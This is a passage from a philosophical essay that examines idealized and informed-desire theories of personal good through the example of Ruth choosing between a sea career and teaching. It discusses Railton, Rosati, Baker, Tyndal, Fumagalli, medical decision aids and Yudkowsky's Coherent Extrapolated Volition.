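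Ruth might therefore learn more from the ratings that sailors like her give the job than from a long account of the night watches. But she can't learn from a rating what the watches are like. A rating was enough for the women because they were predicting only how much they would enjoy the date. Ruth would need more if knowing what life at sea is like would change what she wants apart from enjoyment. And she can't get even a rating for a life that nobody like her has lived.

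Emotional range is a different problem, because extra capacity may not solve it. Ruth can widen hers a little. A month of helping in a classroom may teach her to care whether a particular boy learns to read, as no amount of reading about schools would. But Rosati's difficulty was that some ways of caring exclude others. A woman who finds every parting painful can't also find partings easy, however much she remembers and however fast she thinks. These two characters conflict, so Railton's unlimited powers would not be enough unless one mind could somehow have both and still prefer one life to the other.

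### A million lives

The number of lives to imagine also grows quickly. If Ruth faces 20 choices in her life, each between two options, and every combination is open to her, she has 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible lives. Living all of them, at 80 years each, would take about 84 million years. Twenty is a modest number of choices for a lifetime, and each additional one doubles the total.

Many of these lives overlap. If she makes a choice every four years from birth, two lives that differ only in the last choice are the same for the first 76 years. An informed self who could go back to each fork, and live each stretch only once, would need about 8.4 million years. (She would also have to forget one branch before starting on the next, as in Sobel's amnesia model.)

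Ignoring irrelevant choices reduces the task much further. If only six of the choices affected how she ranks her lives, she would have 64 lives to compare, which would take 5,120 years. If she could also judge each life from a typical week, she would finish in less than fifteen months. And if the choices didn't affect one another, she could try each of the six both ways, in 12 trials.

The last assumption is rarely true. Having a child is very different for a sailor than for a teacher who is home by five. Sampling has its own weakness, because a typical week from her first year at sea wouldn't show her what she would miss about home in her tenth year.

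The larger difficulty is that Ruth would have to know which six choices matter before living any of the lives. She can probably ignore the colour of her front door. It is less clear that she can ignore whether she takes up the cello, since she has never played one and it might become the centre of her life. She could pick the six by what she already cares about, which is sensible if she has to answer the shipping company by Friday. But then she won't discover anything outside her present concerns that would have mattered to her, and full information was supposed to reveal that too.

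### What decision aids achieve

Medicine provides good evidence of what modest help can do. A patient decision aid sets out a medical choice, gives evidence about the benefits and harms of each option, and helps the patient work out which of those benefits and harms she cares about most. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research, has reviewed these aids since 2003. The latest version of its review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), covers 209 randomized trials with 107,698 participants and 71 decisions.

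Patients who used an aid scored 11.9 points higher out of 100 on knowledge than those who had usual care, and were almost twice as likely to judge the risks accurately. The reviewers rated the evidence for both effects as high-certainty. Patients who used an aid were also 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their values. If 40 patients in 100 would do so with usual care, about 70 would with an aid. The reviewers rated this result, which came from 21 trials with 9,377 people, as moderate-certainty.

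These effects are large for so little help. Using an aid during a consultation made it only a minute and a half longer on average, and the comparison patients, who received usual care, had often been given general information too.

But the trials measured success by the patient's own values. If a man would rather accept a small risk of dying from cancer than a larger risk of incontinence, declining the operation matches his values. The trials didn't test whether he would still care so much about incontinence if he had lived with it. Decision aids therefore help people choose means to their ends, and even Hubin thinks information can improve that choice. The aids also left patients less undecided about their values, but the patients may have either discovered what they cared about or settled on something.

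The reviewers found no difference in regret, which is surprising if better-informed people make better choices. Perhaps few patients in either group had much to regret, or perhaps people come to accept whatever they chose. Less regret would have been weak evidence of better choices anyway, since someone can choose the worse option and never regret it.

### Too well informed to deliberate

Baker argues that the other extreme, making Ruth's informed self omniscient, would take away a power she needs.

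Baker argues that an omniscient agent could not deliberate, because she would already be certain, on grounds other than deliberation, of everything she was going to do. Baker adds that a perfectly rational agent must be able to deliberate about something, so nobody could be both omniscient and perfectly rational.

David Hunt challenges the step from being certain to being unable to deliberate. If Ruth knows that she will sail, it doesn't follow that she has to, and only a fatalist would reason as if it did. Baker replies that an omniscient agent would have to reason like a fatalist. An ordinary person who expects to mow the lawn can decide not to and change her expectation. The omniscient agent can't change hers, because she is certain and her decisions can't alter her evidence, such as the state of her brain and the laws of nature. A rational mind also can't decide to do one thing while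 certain that it will do another. So she can't decide otherwise, and since she could only do otherwise by deciding to, she has no other option.

One might instead argue that a perfectly rational agent need not be able to deliberate, because she would want the right things without thinking about it. Baker allows that a theory like Brandt's might escape his argument in this way, since it depends only on whether a desire would persist once the agent knew the facts. But the facts then act on her desires merely as causes, and it is unclear why the resulting desires should count as an improvement.

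The full-information theorist therefore faces a dilemma. If he lets the facts directly shape the informed self's reactions, he has to explain why disgust at digestion doesn't correct the diner's taste for company. If he wants her to reflect on the facts and reject such reactions, then by Baker's argument she can't know everything.

Perhaps the ideal agent could know what she will do but set it aside while she thinks, as a teacher marking essays ignores what she knows about her students' taste in music. Baker objects that it makes sense to ignore a fact only if it is irrelevant or might mislead. Someone who explains *all* reasons by the ideal agent's choices has no independent standard of what would mislead her. Baker concedes that theorists with narrower aims may have one. Railton is explaining only a person's good, so he might be able to say that the adviser can ignore a prediction of her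 own choice because it is no guide to what would be good for Ruth. He would need to justify this without assuming a view about what *is* good for Ruth.

Baker also considers agents who are almost perfect. One doesn't know her own future actions. Another knows them but can't control her desires by deliberating. A third knows them and deliberates anyway, which makes her somewhat incoherent. These three might give different advice, and Baker sees no principled way to decide which is closest to perfection.

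The first is a bigger compromise than it looks, because her actions follow from her character, the state of her brain and the laws of nature. If she doesn't know what she will do, she must either not know some of these facts or fail to draw a conclusion that she can see follows from them. This is awkward for Railton, because facts about the person's psychology are some of the most important on his list.

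### "Knew more, thought faster"

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) proposes a goal for a future artificial intelligence far more capable than people. Under the proposal, the AI should act on what humankind would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together, to the extent that people's wishes would then agree. The proposal combines everyone's wishes, starting from what each individual would want. It requires people to know more than they do now, but not to know everything.

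Some of his examples need very little enhancement. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but he would choose box B if he knew the diamond was there. Someone else plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would find a much simpler way if he thought about it for another week.

Yudkowsky then asks what code Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, would want an AI to have. Fred would need years of education, and chance events during that time might lead him to write different code. Today's Fred might not recognize any of the people he could become. Even so, some of his current wishes already apply. He wouldn't want a machine to cover the solar system with paperclips, although he doesn't know what a paperclip is.

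Yudkowsky calls the gap between a person and her informed wishes "distance". It is short if she would readily agree with the wish once someone explained it, medium if she would need a long education first, and long if she would find the wish incomprehensible. The warning about the solvent is a short distance from Ruth, since she doesn't want to lose her lungs and only needs to be told what the paint does.

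He gives distant wishes less weight, especially when they recommend something. If there were an 80 per cent chance that our unimaginably distant selves would prize cheesecake, for reasons we can't grasp, that might be no reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but it would probably be a reason to stop people destroying it. This caution is sensible when acting on an uncertain prediction, but it is harder to justify as part of a definition of Ruth's good. If the distant Ruth has all the information, the theory gives no reason to trust her less when she recommends something than when she warns against it.

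In a note to their post, crazy88 and Muehlhauser distinguish extrapolating a person from idealizing her. An idealized agent has certain perfections, such as infinite speed of thought, no matter how she got them. An extrapolated agent is the person as she would be after particular changes or experiences, and she need not be perfect in any respect. They classify Yudkowsky's proposal as extrapolation.

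Extrapolation has the advantage of starting from the actual Ruth and following a definite path. If she spends a year aboard ship and then a year in a classroom, there may well be a fact about what she would want at the end, whereas "Ruth with full information" describes several people who want different things. But someone still has to choose the path, and the facts about Ruth don't determine which one.

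In another note to *Moral Realism*, Railton considers reaching his idealized adviser by a path of this kind. We are fairly confident about the effects of small changes in belief. For example, if Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving for it. A large change could be a long series of small ones, so perhaps we could work out step by step what the adviser would want. Railton admits that this depends on "a big 'if'", because the order of the steps must make no difference in the end, and Ruth's taste for company did depend on the order.

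Railton's other suggestion would not require the adviser. People who want very different careers or ways of life usually have different beliefs too, and as their beliefs become more alike, so do their desires. If we had a general theory of how beliefs and desires vary together, we could calculate what a fully informed Ruth would want without imagining her. But we would have to base the theory on real people, who know only a tiny fraction of the facts, and then apply it to someone who knows them all. Desires may also influence beliefs, since sailors may believe good things about the sea because they love it.

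### Keeping the knowledge in a machine

In his comments on crazy88 and Muehlhauser's post, Yudkowsky describes a more concrete way to do without an enhanced human mind. A machine observes a person and builds a model that predicts her decisions. If the model is accurate, it predicts that the woman reaches for the bleach. The machine then separates her ultimate values from her beliefs, replaces those beliefs with its own better model of the world, and runs the decision again. This time the choice is water. The woman never has to learn any chemistry, because the knowledge stays in the machine.

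Ruth's case would work the same way. Suppose being at sea is worth 5 to her for its own sake, clearing her debts is worth another 4, and the teaching post is worth 7 in all. She thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the pay at sea will clear her debts, so she values the job at 5 + 0.9 × 4 = 8.6 and chooses it. The machine has the information that the pay is too low, so it replaces the 90 per cent with zero. The job's value falls to 5, which is less than the teaching post's 7. The machine can also take account of the solvent and the hearing records without Ruth having to hold any of this in mind.

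The method also avoids some of the problems caused by how information is presented. The machine can have all the facts about digestion without changing the diner's taste for company, because the method changes only the model's beliefs and doesn't make him picture anyone chewing. If the machine combines evidence properly, the order in which it learned the facts makes no difference.

It might also deal with Sobel's worry that an informed self would think her actual self better off dead. Yudkowsky suggests that the worry may arise because people judge outcomes against what they are used to and weigh a loss 2 to 2.5 times as heavily as an equal gain. An adviser used to a life worth 100 would see a teaching life worth 40 as a loss of 60, and would weigh that loss as heavily as a gain of at least 120. Ruth, whose present life is worth 35, would see the same teaching life as a gain of 5. Yudkowsky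 would have the machine judge the outcomes themselves and use an accurate model of the actual person to predict how she would react.

But the machine keeps Ruth's ultimate values fixed, so replacing her beliefs corrects only her choice of means, and Hubin could accept every step. The machine also has to separate her values from her beliefs, which will be difficult if, as Carlsmith assumes, people have no definite list of ultimate aims. Yudkowsky agrees that an accurate model of human decisions would be very messy and that extracting coherent aims from it is not simple.

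He compares the task with chess. No computer can work out perfect play, but we can define it exactly, which gives programmers something to approximate. An exact definition of Ruth's good would be valuable for the same reason, even if no machine could apply it fully. But while the rules of chess already define winning, somebody would first have to decide which of Ruth's desires are ultimate and what to do when they conflict.

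Acquaintance is harder to supply than facts. If Ruth wants the sea only because she expects to enjoy it, the machine can replace her estimate of the enjoyment with a better one. But Sidgwick, Lewis and Sobel want her desires to respond to what life at sea is like. Ruth may have no false belief about the night watches for the machine to correct, because she lacks the experience of them, or the ability to imagine it. The machine would have to predict how acquaintance would change what she wants.

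It could perhaps do this from the histories of people like her, or by simulating her at sea in great detail. Yudkowsky warns that a simulation that detailed might itself be a person. He would prefer an abstract model, but he admits he doesn't know how to build something that has values about conscious experiences without having such experiences itself. He compares the problem to trying to "accurately model things getting wet without modeling any water".

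This may be less of an obstacle if the machine only has to predict desires. A doctor who has never had a migraine knows that a patient with one will want it to stop. Likewise, a machine with no experience of the sea might correctly predict that Ruth would ask to go home after a month. Knowing how acquaintance would affect her desires is enough to find out what an acquainted Ruth would want.

Greater capability isn't enough for deciding which of Ruth's desires to follow. Yudkowsky notes that if he were addicted to heroin, he would think it an absolutely great idea, but he doesn't want a machine to give him heroin for that reason. He wants it to judge his possible futures by his current values, including his current views about satisfying new desires. This works for heroin because he already objects to becoming an addict. Ruth has no such objection to becoming a sailor or a teacher, and whichever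 career she took up, she would come to prefer it to the other. If her current values didn't favour either, a machine that predicted both preferences perfectly still couldn't determine which to use, and more speed or memory wouldn't help.

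## Should the standard be lowered to what a person could actually learn?

Giving Ruth's informed self more knowledge and greater powers makes that self less like Ruth, so Ruth may have less reason to care what her informed self wants. Several philosophers therefore propose an informed self who knows only what the actual person could find out or at least come to accept.

### Advice that leaves her unmoved

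Rosati opens her article with choices between very different lives, such as a religious and a secular one, or one that develops the intellect and one that develops empathy. She doubts that one adviser could fully appreciate both, but her other objection applies even if one could. As Shemmer reports, Rosati assumes that a person's good must be able to engage her. If Ruth's informed self would want her to teach, learning that she would want this must have some "pull" for Ruth, even if teaching still doesn't appeal to her.

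Norlin explains how an adviser's greater powers could break this connection. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults. To grasp how much this hurts them, her adviser must be able to empathize with them, and will then probably want her to stop. But if the woman has no empathy herself, that wish may not move her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate needn't order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her wants her to.

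Norlin regards it as an empirical question whether real people would care what their advisers wanted. Ruth might ignore her adviser's warning about her lungs because she had just quarrelled with her sister, and that can't be enough to cancel the adviser's authority. Rosati allows for this by asking how the person would react in "ordinary optimal conditions", in which she is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. The woman without empathy could meet both conditions and still not care what her adviser wanted.

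According to Shemmer, Rosati is unsure how much this proves. She grants that we can give an informed self authority if it addresses the concerns that made us look for a better-informed point of view. Ruth, for example, might consult hers because she is afraid of wasting her life. But Rosati adds that becoming fully informed would change a person so much that she might acquire traits we would find repugnant.

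### The adviser as a planner for someone else

The chocolate pie example makes the objection look stronger than it is. Railton's adviser decides what to want for the actual person, so if she hates chocolate, the adviser would not want her to have the pie.

Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, develops this point for reasons to act. She uses an example that Michael Smith adapted from Gary Watson, in which a squash player loses so humiliatingly that she wants to smash her racket into her opponent's face. A perfectly rational version of her would walk over and shake hands. If the actual player walked over, she would hit her opponent, so her adviser wants her to leave the court and calm down.

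The adviser can't take all of the player's psychology as given, or she would have to respect a desire to drink petrol. Tubert proposes sorting desires by whether they rest on other desires through reasoning. For example, someone may want to catch the number 5 bus because she wants to go to the beach. The adviser corrects this desire if the reasoning is bad or the bus goes elsewhere. If someone just wakes up wanting to be at the beach, that desire rests on no other, and the adviser treats it as part of the circumstances.

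This answers most of the authority objection, because the adviser works from concerns that Ruth already has. But it also means that information never corrects what Ruth wants for its own sake, and the claim that it can was what set full-information accounts apart from Hubin's view. Tubert's adviser could warn the woman who lacks empathy that she will end up alone, if she minds being alone, but couldn't want her to be kinder for her friends' sake.

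Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, tries to keep more of the original theory. Rosati objected that the theory identifies a person with her current motives and so can't help her decide what kind of person to be. Beaulieu answers that a person's ideals are among her motives. If Ruth is impatient with children and wishes she weren't, her adviser can take that wish into account and might want her to teach partly because teaching would make her more patient. This is a good reply for people who have such ideals, but the woman without empathy may have no wish to change.

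Beaulieu also argues that full information would change a person's motives for the better. That is hard to establish by asking Ruth's informed self, because she will usually approve of whatever changes produced her. Beaulieu could instead judge the changes by Ruth's present ideals, but then only changes that serve those ideals would count as beneficial.

### Better off dead

Sobel's worry that a vastly superior self might think her actual self better off dead is an extreme case of the same problem. A woman who reads forty languages and learns that an injury will leave her with one might feel that she would rather die, although many people know only one language and are glad to be alive. Ruth's informed self might react the same way if she compared Ruth's life with her own.

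Accurately predicting Ruth's reactions, as Yudkowsky suggested, would correct for the contrast between the two lives. But the informed self may also have come to care about different things. If she thinks only proofs that no human could follow are worth living for, she can predict that Ruth will be happy and still see no point in Ruth's life. She isn't mistaken about any fact, so better predictions won't change her mind.

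Tubert's rule would help here. If Ruth's wish to go on living doesn't rest on any other desire, her adviser has to take it as given. A lower standard of information would also help, since Ruth would be unlikely to conclude that her old life was worthless if she had only spent a month reading about both jobs. But even an adviser with ordinary human abilities can acquire the wrong concerns. Gibbard's official lost his honesty by thinking about what bribes could buy.

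### Only what the person could accept

Shemmer arrives at a lower standard by asking what an adviser could *reasonably* want. He imagines holding a glass of bitter lemonade, which he dislikes, but believing it is gin. His adviser presumably wants him not to want it. But if he suddenly stopped wanting it while still believing it was gin, nothing he knew would explain the change. Shemmer thinks it would normally be crazy to wish for such a break in someone's psychology. The adviser could instead imagine him with all the information, but then she would be imagining another adviser, and what is good for him would no longer differ from what is good for her.

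Shemmer's solution is that the adviser may want only those changes that the person she advises could reasonably make on learning that she wants them. This is the same filter that excluded advice to convert to a religion or to prefer vanilla. Her advice about the glass passes because anyone can test what is in it.

The filter also excludes advice that depends on private experience. For example, the adviser might tell a man that mangoes give exactly the delight he once got from a certain ice cream. He would like to feel that delight again, but nobody can check that the two feelings are the same. The adviser also cannot rely on her own tastes, because they may change with each new experience. She can use only publicly available information about how he can get what he already wants or has good reason to want.

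The first step of this argument is questionable because people often want a result without wanting it to come about in a bizarre way. A father can want his daughter to enjoy vegetables without wanting her to wake up one day loving cabbage for no apparent reason.

Shemmer accepts that his result conflicts with common sense. He imagines going to a James Bond film because he is in the mood for an action movie. The film is good of its kind, but watching it makes him wish he had seen something subtler. Most people would say a good drama would have been better for him. On Shemmer's account, the adviser couldn't have recommended one, because no information Shemmer could have had beforehand would have justified changing his mind. He concludes that we have to give up either the theory or the intuition.

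The conflict may be smaller than he thinks. Suppose a friend had correctly predicted which of the last ten films he would regret seeing. The friend's public record would give him a good reason to choose the drama, as long as he wants to avoid evenings he will regret. He wouldn't need to know what watching either film would be like.

### How low?

Norlin points out that Rosati's objections apply only to theories on which a person must know everything about her options. He suggests that Rosati might accept an account based on everything the person is *capable* of knowing.

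What a person could learn is not always a single set of facts. Suppose forty facts bear on Ruth's choice, she can learn one a day, and the ship sails in thirty days. She could learn any thirty of the forty, and there are about 848 million ways to choose them. Since some facts matter only in combination, what she wants might depend on which thirty she learned. Rosati's phrase "available information" resembles Brandt's limit and needs a similar definition.

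The political philosopher Gerald Gaus bases the limit on how much thinking we can expect of someone. Tyndal sets out and criticizes this view in *Moderate Idealization and Information Acquisition Responsibilities*. Gaus is concerned with which reasons we can say a person has. He rejects full idealization because a perfectly informed counterpart would accept reasons that we can't expect the actual person to reach. If we justified an action by those reasons, we would have justified it only to the counterpart. But Gaus doesn't accept every reason people think they have, since some of their beliefs are crazy.

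On Gaus's view, someone has a sufficient reason if a "respectable amount" of good reasoning would lead her to conclude that she has the reason and that nothing defeats it. He admits that this standard is "often vague and always contextual". It can still be fairly demanding, because people have access to expert advice. His example is all the new reasons a person has after twenty minutes on the medical website WebMD.

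He also adapts an example from Mill in which a man comes to a bridge that looks unsafe. The man has no reason to cross it, but he would have one if he were a civil engineer who had just completed a study showing that the bridge was much safer than it looked.

### Which facts does she have to look up?

Tyndal replies that the engineer need not have reasoned any more than the other man, because the important difference is that he has more information. Requiring a "respectable amount" of information as well doesn't solve this problem. A woman who has spent six hours on Wikipedia has taken in plenty, but that doesn't answer the complaint that she should have listened to her voicemail. Requiring a certain amount of effort has the same weakness, since she might search hard and still miss the one fact that matters.

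A moderate standard therefore has to say *which* accessible facts a person is responsible for finding out. Tyndal offers a first sketch of a criterion. The person must be aware of the decision that the fact bears on, and at least one of the following must also hold:

- her society or profession expects people in her position to know the fact;
- she has learned from a generally reliable source how to find it;
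- she has made a commitment that requires her to know it;
- the decision is exceptionally important, and she has time to investigate thoroughly.

Most of the cases below come from Tyndal's discussion of these conditions, though he takes the doctor case from Holly Smith. The verdicts follow from applying the criterion as he states it.

| Case | Aware of the decision? | Further condition | Responsible for the fact? |
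|---|---|---|---|
| Susan buys a house without an inspection, and it has mould | yes | buyers customarily get an inspection | yes |
| An old chemical spill has corroded the water pipe to Susan's house | yes | apparently none | no |
| The pipe is corroded, and the inspector advised Susan to get an environmental report | yes | advice from a reliable source | yes |
| A doctor in 1954 damages a baby's eyes with too much oxygen, not having read the latest issue of his journal | yes | professional standards, if they require him to read it | depends on the standards |
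| A woman hasn't heard a voicemail about her father, who is in hospital | no | irrelevant | no |
| Vance doesn't know that his cholesterol is dangerously high | no | irrelevant | no |

These are plausible verdicts about whom to blame, but two of the conditions are problematic. One of Tyndal's examples of an exceptionally important decision is whether to put one's life savings into an unproven investment. Many people put their life savings into a house, so the last condition might require Susan to get the environmental report even if nobody had mentioned it. According to Tyndal, that condition applies when we can reasonably expect her to get the information, but the criterion was meant to determine whether we can reasonably expect that.

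The requirement of awareness is also too strict for one of Tyndal's own cases. Joey has agreed to manage his family's finances, and Tyndal thinks this commits him to knowing when the phone bill is due, whether or not the question is on his mind. But read literally, the criterion excuses Joey if he has forgotten about the bill altogether. Tyndal could fix this by adding that a person is responsible for staying aware of whatever she has promised to look after.

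In Ruth's case, the hearing records probably count, because choosing a career is important and she has a month to look for them. The solvent doesn't count, because no custom, source or promise could lead her to a discovery that nobody will make for thirty years.

### Where to stop

Tyndal's criterion tests whether someone investigated responsibly. Passing such a test doesn't settle what is good for her, as a simple calculation shows.

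Suppose Susan can get an inspection for 400 pounds. The chance of mould is 5 per cent, and removing it would cost 12,000 pounds. If the inspection is sure to find any mould, and she could then buy an equally good house elsewhere, it saves her an average of 600 pounds, which is more than it costs. An environmental report costs another 100 pounds. If one house in 500 has a corroded pipe and the repair costs 8,000 pounds, the report saves her only 16 pounds on average, so it is sensible to go without the report. But if her house does have a corroded pipe, she will still have to pay 8,000 pounds to repair it.

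Susan can at least do this calculation, because she knows what she wants from a house, but Ruth can't do it for facts that might change what she wants for its own sake. Suppose Ruth wonders whether to spend one more day finding out why she loved the harbour as a child. If the answer would reveal something about her good, the day may be well spent, but if it would merely put her off the sea, she may do better to stop. She can't tell when to stop unless she knows which facts are relevant to her good, so a theorist who lowers the standard to avoid defining relevance still has to define it.

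### Just beyond the limit

The best argument against lowering the standard is that a fact can matter to a person even if she has no way of learning it. Suppose Ruth has a small tumour that causes no symptoms. If she takes the teaching post, a routine examination next spring will find it in time to treat it. If she goes to sea, nobody will find it until it is too late. She has no reason to suspect it, no record mentions it, and a month of careful thought would not reveal it. An informed self who knew only what Ruth could find out might therefore want her to sail, even though she would then die of the tumour and she very much wants to live.

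Extending the limit doesn't solve the problem, because there could always be an illness just beyond it. A limit also makes Ruth's good depend on seemingly unrelated events. If the solvent counts only once scientists know about it, the voyage becomes bad for her on the day they publish their results, although neither the paint nor her lungs have changed.

Loeb's "epistemic intuition" is the thought that our fully informed motives are better than our uninformed ones. Anyone who shares it will want to know why learning more should stop improving Ruth's motives exactly at the limit of what she can learn.

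Tyndal answers by distinguishing the reasons a person *has* from the reasons *there are*, but by making this distinction he concedes the point about well-being. He writes that Vance needs to decide how to manage his cholesterol even though Vance knows nothing about it. There can be a reason for Vance to see a doctor even if we can't say he has that reason. Tyndal wants a limit because he thinks it authoritarian to demand that people act on information they had no responsibility to acquire. That is a good reason not to blame Ruth for sailing, but how well her life goes depends on the tumour whether or not anyone could blame her.

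A theorist could try to limit the informed self's mental powers without limiting which facts she could be told. Ruth's informed self would have ordinary human powers, and someone who knew everything would choose thirty facts to tell her, including the tumour and the solvent. She would remain enough like Ruth for her wishes to have some authority. This seems better than limiting her to accessible facts, but whoever chose the thirty would need a way to decide which facts are relevant. Choosing the facts that affect whether Ruth gets what she already wants would be straightforward, at least in principle, but it would then be unclear why she needs an informed self at all.

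### Doing without idealization

The simplest desire theory counts a person's actual desires and doesn't idealize them. Heathwood (2014) reports in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that most of the theory's supporters think satisfying a stronger desire does more good, though they disagree about whether it matters how long the person has had the desire. The theory easily explains why the tumour matters. Ruth already wants to live, and whether she gets what she wants depends on all the facts, known or not.

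The theory still has to deal with defective desires, such as a thirsty hiker's desire to drink from a river he doesn't know is polluted. In a note in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) mentions Heathwood's reply that satisfying an ill-informed desire can frustrate the person's weightier desires. Suppose the hiker's desire to drink has a strength of 3 and his desire to stay well has a strength of 20. Drinking satisfies the first and frustrates the second, for a total of 3 − 20 = −17, while staying thirsty gives 20 − 3 = 17. The drink is therefore bad for him overall by the standard of his current desires.

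Murphy rejects two reasons for moving from actual to informed desires. The first is that people have desires based on false beliefs, which Murphy thinks the simple theory can deal with in a principled way. The second is that a desire counts for less if a false belief caused it, which he sees no reason to accept. Suppose Ruth first became interested in ships because she wrongly believed that her grandfather was a captain. If she now loves the sea for its own sake, it is hard to see why that mistake should make sailing any less good for her.

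The blog post *desires based on false beliefs* (2010) handles the first kind of case by treating most such desires as conditional. A man who wants to harm Joe because of a belief about him normally wants this only *if* the belief is true, so if it is false, harming Joe won't give him what he wanted. Similarly, the woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart probably wants to marry him only if they are compatible. The man might instead want to harm Joe whether or not the belief is true, even though learning more would in fact end the desire. The post argues that a subjectivist should then give the information no weight, because its effect is merely causal.

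The condition may often be hard to identify, and we might then have to ask what the person would want if she knew the truth. But her answer would only be evidence about a desire she already has, so the theory still wouldn't need her informed wishes to determine her good.

The pineapple case is harder, because the man who would love pineapple has no desire for it, conditional or otherwise. Eden Lin, in a 2019 paper arguing that subjectivists needn't idealize, proposes that what is good for someone in a possible life depends on the attitudes she has *in that life*. In the life in which the man eats pineapple, he likes it, so we can say it is good for him there without imagining him with perfect information.

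This also lets us judge which career is better for Ruth without choosing between her later selves. After ten years at sea she would rate that life 9, and after ten years in the classroom she would rate teaching 8. If we can compare the two scales, life at sea is slightly better for her. But Sidgwick's contented pig might also rate his life 9, and a theorist who relies on the pig's attitudes can't use Sidgwick's solution, which is to have him choose before he becomes a pig.

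The simple theory also has trouble with information that would give a person a new aim. Suppose Ruth has a year to live whatever she does, and doesn't know it. If she knew, she would want for the first time, and for its own sake, to make peace with her brother. The simple theory implies that making peace would not be good for her in itself, since she doesn't want it now. Many people would say it would be good for her. Dorsey argues that subjectivism, properly understood, does require idealized attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists think.

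### Fumagalli's intermediate standard

Fumagalli defends a position between actual and ideal preferences. He defines informed preferences as those that people are *able* to form from accurate information and considered judgement about their options and circumstances. Ideal preferences are those that people would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive powers, and he calls theories based on them untenable.

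Fumagalli's standard comes in degrees. A preference can meet it even if the person lacks some information or isn't perfectly consistent, and how much she must know can vary with who she is and what she is choosing. He doesn't regard this variation as a defect, but it means that Tyndal's question about particular facts has to be answered case by case.

Critics object that nobody can work out what someone's informed preferences are. Fumagalli answers with a method from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, which ranks options by people's choices. One option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If her choice varies with how the options are presented, the method doesn't rank them unless one of her choices was a mistake. A choice is a mistake if it rests on a description of the options that conflicts with information available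 to her, and she would have chosen differently without that error.

When people's choices vary, the method can still narrow the range of what something might be worth to them. Suppose a shopper offers between 19 and 24 dollars for Hsee's smaller dictionary and between 20 and 27 for the larger, depending on how they are presented. An economist can conclude that the smaller one is worth between 19 and 24 dollars to the shopper, even though the ranges overlap too much to show which dictionary the shopper values more.

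Fumagalli favors informed preferences because he thinks satisfying them tends to give people higher "welfare-relevant payoffs" than satisfying ill-informed ones. This is persuasive when the payoffs are goals that people already have, and he cites cases of that kind. It is less persuasive for intrinsic desires, because the size of the payoff depends on which desires we use to measure it, as with Ruth's film about life on board.

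The tumour is a problem for this standard too. If accurate information about Ruth's circumstances includes only what someone could tell her, she can't form a preference that takes the tumour into account. Fumagalli could demand more information when a person's life depends on a choice, but neither Ruth nor anyone advising her knows that her life depends on this one.
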